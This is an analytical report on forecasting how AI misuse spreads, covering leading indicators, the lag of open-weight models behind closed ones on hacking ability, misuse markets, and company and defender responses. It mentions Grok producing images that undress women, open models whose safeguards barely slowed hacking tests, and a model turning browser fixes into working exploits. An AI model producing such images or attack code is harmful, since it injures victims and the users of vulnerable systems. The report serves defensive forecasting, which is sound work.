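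How quickly a misuse spreads depends mainly on how much learning and reorganisation it needs. Making a fake nude with a one-click tool needs almost none, and Grok's output of images rose 14-fold in nine days. The company that ran the tool was the only institution between the user and the picture. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up better for fraud businesses and hacking groups. Nearly four years passed between ChatGPT's release and the marked rise that the NCSC reported, and forum members had no head start with coding tools. AI agents that do more of the work themselves would reduce the learning that hacking requires, making it more like one-click misuse.

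The two sides sometimes overlook that defenders are institutions too, and can also be slow to adopt AI. The NCSC thought it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not, and saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. If hospitals and small companies take years to adopt better protection, harm can grow quickly even when few new offenders take up AI.

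## Early signs that could warn forecasters and AI companies

A warning helps defenders who adapt slowly only if it comes long before the harm. Forecasters therefore look for leading indicators, measurements that change before uptake does. The candidates fall into six groups. Few have a known lead time, because estimating one requires records of both the sign and what followed.

| Group | What it measures | Who holds the data | Lead time seen so far | How it misleads |
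|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | How soon open-weight models match closed ones and run on home computers | Testers, mostly in public | 2 to 10 months from closed to open model | Offenders may not need the better model |
| Friction | Steps, skill and price, and arrival in a mainstream product | Anyone who tries the product | About seven months for Grok | Easy tools can go unused |
| Markets | Resellers, tutorials, support services and prices | Researchers and security firms with forum archives | None reliably measured | Sellers exaggerate, and skilled users keep quiet |
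| Norms | Believed peer use, expected disapproval, open boasting | Survey organisations | About a year for marijuana in the 1990s, then the link failed | Averages hide small groups |
| Demand | Searches, downloads, refused requests | Search engines, app stores, AI companies | Unknown | Curiosity and better filters look like growth |
| Harm | Reports to helplines, schools and police | Charities, schools, police | Months, but only for places not yet affected | Publicity increases reporting |

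### How soon open models catch up

The delay between a closed model, which runs only on its developer's computers, and an equally capable open-weight model is roughly the time before anyone can use that capability without supervision. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare.

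Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. The best open model of late 2026 was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Forecasters should compare lags at release, or average them over several releases.

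Other groups have used other tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averaged the gap in general ability since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks each kind of model can complete. AISI and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* both measured hacking skills. The post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, eight of which have data that are not public.

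| Ability tested | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka's measure) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General, average since January | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, AISI's tests | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Barry's comparison | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Various, public tests | May 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Various, private tests | May 2026 | 8–10 months |

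The gap between open and closed models is nearly twice as large on private tests as on public ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public tests. It is unclear whether hacking ability takes longer to spread than general ability. Epoch AI's figures suggest it does, but CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found the opposite for an open model from June 2026. That model matched the general ability of a closed model from six months earlier and the hacking ability of one from four months earlier.

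Extrapolating trends in the lag between open and closed models is risky. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to one index and projected that the gap would close on that date. When Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 tests, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different index. It would be the same mistake to extrapolate Mozilla's figures, which imply that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

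The lag can also stay the same while the danger grows. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the lag had broadly held but that openly available models had become more capable at hacking. Forecasters therefore need to track how capable these models are as well as how far they lag.

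Home computers matter because nobody else can see what runs on them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. The text reproduced by Longterm Wiki puts the delay at 6 to 12 months for a card costing under $2,500, but adds that the real delay may be longer because developers often optimise small models for particular tests.

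The autumn of 2026 offers a partial test of this sign. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. Adding 4 to 7 months gives August to November, and the NCSC dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The dates don't quite show a successful warning, though, because the open model that matched a closed model of June 2026 on AISI's simulated attacks became downloadable only in November, so the September attackers must have used something weaker.

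A likely reason, according to Sanabria (2026) in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, is that criminals want easy money, won't do extra work unless forced to, and can still make good use of flaws that are years old. Sanabria also expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack. A forecaster can therefore use the lag to estimate when an ability will escape supervision, but offenders may find a use for it well before or after that.

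### Steps, skill and price

A researcher can measure friction by asking people without special skills to attempt a harmless version of the task, then recording the steps, the time, the cost and how many succeed. Repeating the test every few months would show whether the task was getting easier. Friction can fall well before misuse grows. About seven months passed between Grok's first known responses to requests to undress women and the wave of January 2026.

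Prices are easier to track. According to Epoch AI, the price of AI output of a given quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or by about half every seven months. Open models can be cheaper still. AISI paid $12.50 per task for a closed model and $0.28 for an open one released five months later, on tasks that both solved every time.

Falling AI prices matter most when they make a crime profitable. Suppose one fraudulent message in 10,000 earns a criminal $1,000, so each message is worth 10 cents on average. If an AI system costs 28 cents per message, the criminal loses money. If that price halves every seven months, the fraud would become profitable in about ten months. A forecaster who knows roughly what the fraud earns can therefore estimate when it will become profitable, although banks and victims may become more careful in the meantime and reduce those earnings.

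Forecasters can also track the cost of skilled attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. Defenders can repeat such measurements without waiting for criminals to try the attacks.

Rules on access may also slow adoption. Zhou and colleagues built a system to forecast interest in open language models before launch. It predicted less adoption, and a wider range of outcomes, for models whose users had to accept terms first. This finding is based on only 12 models, and the five with such terms all came from Google or Meta, so it is hard to separate the effect of the terms from that of the company. The study also measured adoption by "likes" on a website instead of by use.

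### Prices and missing markets

Hughes and colleagues proposed using the price of made-to-order fake nudes to measure how well guardrails work. The price should rise if guardrails improve and collapse if a mainstream product starts making the pictures for free.

Price alone can mislead, because a falling price can mean that misuse is growing or shrinking. Suppose the price of a picture drops from $1 to 20 cents. If sellers are also handling more orders, the pictures have probably become easier to make. If orders have fallen sharply, customers may have lost interest, or they may be making the pictures themselves with a free tool, in which case misuse is growing while the market shrinks. Researchers therefore also need the number of sales, which sellers have reason to inflate. The proposal so far rests on a single price list from 2023, so nobody knows how far ahead of uptake a price change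 comes.

The absence of a market can also mislead forecasters. Hughes and colleagues found nobody on the forums selling AI agents to run attack services or manage networks of hijacked computers, but the reported rise in attacks began less than two months after their data ended.

New kinds of service may be a better sign than the total number of advertisements. In 2026, forum members began asking more often for someone to remove the watermarks that AI companies add to images, which suggests that some buyers wanted to pass the images off as real. Offers of resold access to commercial models also multiplied, but many were frauds against other criminals, so counting them would have overestimated the supply.

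### What people believe and what they ask for

Researchers can survey students about how many classmates they think have made a fake nude, what their friends would say if they found out, and whether anyone boasts about it openly. Nobody has repeated such questions for long enough to learn whether the answers change before behaviour does. In the marijuana surveys, attitudes changed about a year before use did in the early 1990s, but that relationship did not last.

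Even if perceived risk does fall a year before use rises, that may be too little warning to act on. Between 1991 and 1997, the share of pupils who saw great risk in marijuana fell by about 3.5 points a year. Chance can produce a difference of about that size between two surveys of 1,000 people each. A forecaster using surveys this small would need roughly a year to be confident of the change, and by then use would be rising. Larger samples would help, as would surveying the same schools repeatedly, so that differences between schools do not obscure the trend.

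AI companies have a more direct sign, because people who ask a model for something harmful reveal their intention even when it refuses. But refusal counts can be misleading. If a company's filter catches 40% of harmful requests in January and an improved one catches 80% in June, refusals double even if the number of harmful requests stays the same. One determined person may also account for hundreds of refusals.

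A company could avoid both problems by having reviewers check a random sample of all requests each quarter, whether or not the model refused them, and by counting accounts instead of requests. Measuring rare misuse takes large samples. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten harmful requests, typically give or take three by chance. Reviewing so many private conversations also intrudes on users' privacy. The company could reduce this intrusion by having software select suspicious requests and people check for the software's errors.

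Search and app store data are weaker evidence. A search for nudify tools may come from a curious teenager, a worried parent or a journalist, and searches rise after news coverage. Downloads of general photo editors are a poor measure of abuse. Searches that include the word "free" or the name of a payment method might indicate more serious intent, but no published study has tested this.

### Reports of harm

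Helplines, schools and police learn of a practice only after it has hurt someone, but their reports can still warn other places. In South Korea, police recorded a rising number of sexual deepfake cases for months before the scandal of August 2024. School authorities there, and in countries with similar pupils and phones, could have acted on the rise if anyone had published monthly figures.

Helplines may notice a change sooner than the police, since victims can call without making a formal complaint. A useful helpline record would include the date of the incident as well as the date of the call. Otherwise, old cases reported because of a publicity campaign will look like a new wave of incidents.

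Reports of software flaws are harder to interpret. A publicly reported flaw may be one that a defender found first, so a rise in the count can be good or bad news. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of disclosures in October 2026 as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but also thinks that the strain on the people who respond to security emergencies "seems like the system working".

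### The false-alarm problem

Even a good sign will often be wrong if the event it predicts is rare. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of worrying AI capabilities eventually spread widely, and that a sign appears in 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 capabilities, the results would be as follows.

| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads widely | 40 | 10 | 50 |
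| Does not | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

When the sign appears, the chance that the capability will spread widely is 40 in 135, or about 30%. That is six times the starting figure of 5%, but about seven alarms in ten are false. When the sign is absent, the chance falls to about 1%. These results depend heavily on the starting figure. If only 1% of capabilities spread widely, seeing the sign would raise the chance to 7%, and if 20% do, to 67%.

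Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more common. Suppose a forecaster checks every quarter for two years, and each check has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, so about 541 of the 950 harmless capabilities would set off an alarm at some point. Even if the sign eventually appeared for all 50 of the others, only 8% of the flagged capabilities would spread. Requiring the sign in two successive quarters cuts the chance of a false alarm from 57% to about 6%, but it delays the warning by three months, a large part of a lag of 4 to 7 months.

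A second sign helps if it adds new information. If it has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, it will appear for 32 of the 40 spreading capabilities and about 10 of the 95 false alarms. The chance that a capability showing both signs will spread then rises to 77%. But signs are seldom independent. One viral news story can produce searches, downloads, forum talk and helpline calls within a week. If this overlap makes the second sign appear in 90% of the true cases and 60% of the false alarms, the chance rises only to 39%.

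A 30% chance that a capability will spread can still justify action. A $1 million precaution is worth its cost on average if it would prevent more than about $3.4 million of harm when the capability does spread. Cheap, reversible measures easily meet that threshold, but abandoning a popular product may not.

No one yet knows the real error rates for any sign in the table. To estimate them, researchers would have to list capabilities before the outcome is known, record on a fixed date which signs are present, and track the harmful uses that don't spread as carefully as those that do.

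### A forecast from start to finish

In one hypothetical misuse, shoppers use an AI image editor to make an undamaged purchase look broken and then claim a refund. All the numbers below are invented to show the method.

The forecaster first defines the population and the use. The question might be "By the end of 2028, what share of adults who shop online in this country will have sent a seller at least one AI-altered picture to get a refund they were not owed?" The current share is about 0.2%, according to surveys and retailers' records. If the two sources disagree, the forecaster should run the whole procedure with each starting figure.

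The next step is to choose a reference class of past cases for comparison. At its peak, file-sharing reached about a fifth of American internet users. Phone cloning affected perhaps 1% to 2% of accounts, and about 2% of American teenagers have made fake nudes of real people. The list should also include feared frauds that never grew, such as SIM card cloning. Reference cases are worth the effort, because when Zhou and colleagues removed them from their system, its average error rose by 13%, compared with 5% when they removed the product descriptions.

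The forecaster uses these cases to set a range of possible ceilings. For example, they might give a 60% chance to a ceiling of 0.5%, a 30% chance to 2% and a 10% chance to 10%. Reaching the 10% ceiling would require attitudes about as relaxed as those toward file-sharing.

The forecaster next lists the frictions and judges which might disappear. A shopper has to find an image editor, describe the damage convincingly, file a claim and risk losing their account. Some sellers also ask for the item back, which no image editor can get around. If these obstacles stay, the forecaster assumes an early growth rate of 0.5 a year, or about 65% more users each year. If the whole process takes only one tap, the assumed rate is 1.5, which multiplies early users by about 4.5 each year. The forecaster assumes a 40% chance of this. The logistic curve then gives the following uptake after two years.

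| Ceiling | Chance of this ceiling | Frictions stay (60%) | Frictions disappear (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.32% | 0.47% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.46% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.53% | 2.9% |

Uptake passes 1% only if the frictions disappear and the ceiling is at least 2%. The chance of both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. That is probably a little low, because removing the frictions would also raise the ceiling by tempting people who would otherwise never have tried. The most likely result is between 0.3% and 0.5%.

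Each quarter, the forecaster checks the six groups of signs and updates the estimate. Suppose tutorials appear on a popular video site, and the forecaster had judged in advance that this would happen in 60% of the serious futures, where uptake passes 1%, and in 20% of the others. Of 100 possible futures, about 10 of the 16 serious ones and 17 of the other 84 would include the tutorials, so the chance of a serious future rises from 16% to 36%. Next quarter, retailers report no increase in claims for damaged goods. If that would happen in 30% of the serious futures and 80% of the others, the chance falls to 18%. If phone makers built the editing feature into their cameras and retailers stopped asking for items back, the forecaster would remove the column in which frictions stay from the table, and the original 16% would become 40%.

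Forecasters should write down the signs they expect in advance, because it is easy to decide afterwards that any event confirms the forecast. They should also record which signs fail to appear. Judging the method would take a few hundred such forecasts.

Forecasters should gradually rely less on the reference class and more on early data about the misuse itself. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, five days of observations visibly narrowed the range of outcomes forecast for a new model. However, that forecast covered only the next five days, and misuse data arrive far more slowly and contain more errors.

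### What AI companies can do with a warning

A company that receives a warning before launch can delay the product or release it to a small group first, which lets it see how people misuse the product while it has few users. For hacking, it can give security teams access first. If developers of open models depend on the public release to catch up, for example by training on the closed model's answers, a three-month head start would give security teams 7 to 10 months before an open model catches up, instead of 4 to 7. If those developers advance independently, the open model will arrive on the same date, and the delay will only keep offenders from using the closed model until its public release.

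One company's delay also achieves little if a rival releases something similar. Companies therefore have reason to share warnings with each other and with governments, and delay is more useful when only one or two companies have the capability.

After launch, a company can change what the product does by default. It might require extra checks before editing photographs of real people, limit how many pictures a new account can make, or keep the results private instead of posting them. These changes take little effort and can be undone, so they are reasonable even when a warning is probably false. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights has to act on the warning before release.

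AISI found that safeguards on recent open models hardly impeded its hacking tests. CAISI had similar results for the June 2026 model, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping to build attacks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

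Companies can also share how often people attempt misuse. So far, Google and Anthropic have mainly described particular offenders and their methods, without giving rates. A more useful report would give the number of accounts per 100,000 that attempted each kind of misuse, the result of the random review, and any changes to the filter. With four quarters of these figures from several companies, forecasters could begin to measure how much advance warning refused requests give.

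Companies have reasons not to publish figures on misuse. A rising figure could attract lawsuits, and a company that reported honestly would look worse than one that never checked. A large number might also encourage imitation by suggesting that the misuse is common. Companies could lower these risks by giving their figures to a trusted body that combines them before publication, or by publishing rates for categories broad enough not to advertise a new method.

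### Preparing for capabilities that will spread anyway

Restrictions on AI models become less effective as more people become able to build their own. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model that refuses all questions about viruses may hinder many medical students as well as a few terrorists.

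The paper therefore recommends adaptation, which means reducing the harm from a capability without changing how far it spreads. Adaptation can take three forms: avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For the refund fraud, a retailer could close the accounts of cheats (avoidance), ask for the broken item back (defence) and insure small sellers against losses (remedy). Defence against fake nudes is much harder, because the harm begins when someone makes or shares the picture. Schools would have to rely on avoidance, such as clear and credible penalties, and on remedy, such as fast removal and support for the victim.

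The paper compares this with road safety and smoking in Britain, where harm rose and later fell as society adjusted. That adjustment took decades and needed deliberate effort, including speed limits and safety campaigns. The paper offers its measures as illustrations and does not test whether they work, so forecasters cannot assume they will reduce harm by any particular amount.

Commentators disagree about whether defenders can adapt within a lag of a few months. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used an open model to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

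Part of the hospital's problem is deciding what to do first. A warning four months ahead comes too late for measures that take years, such as replacing old equipment, but it leaves time for those that take days, such as installing an available security fix or requiring a second person to approve large payments. The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly used old weaknesses, so these quick measures would have been worth taking even if the forecast of AI-driven attacks had been wrong.
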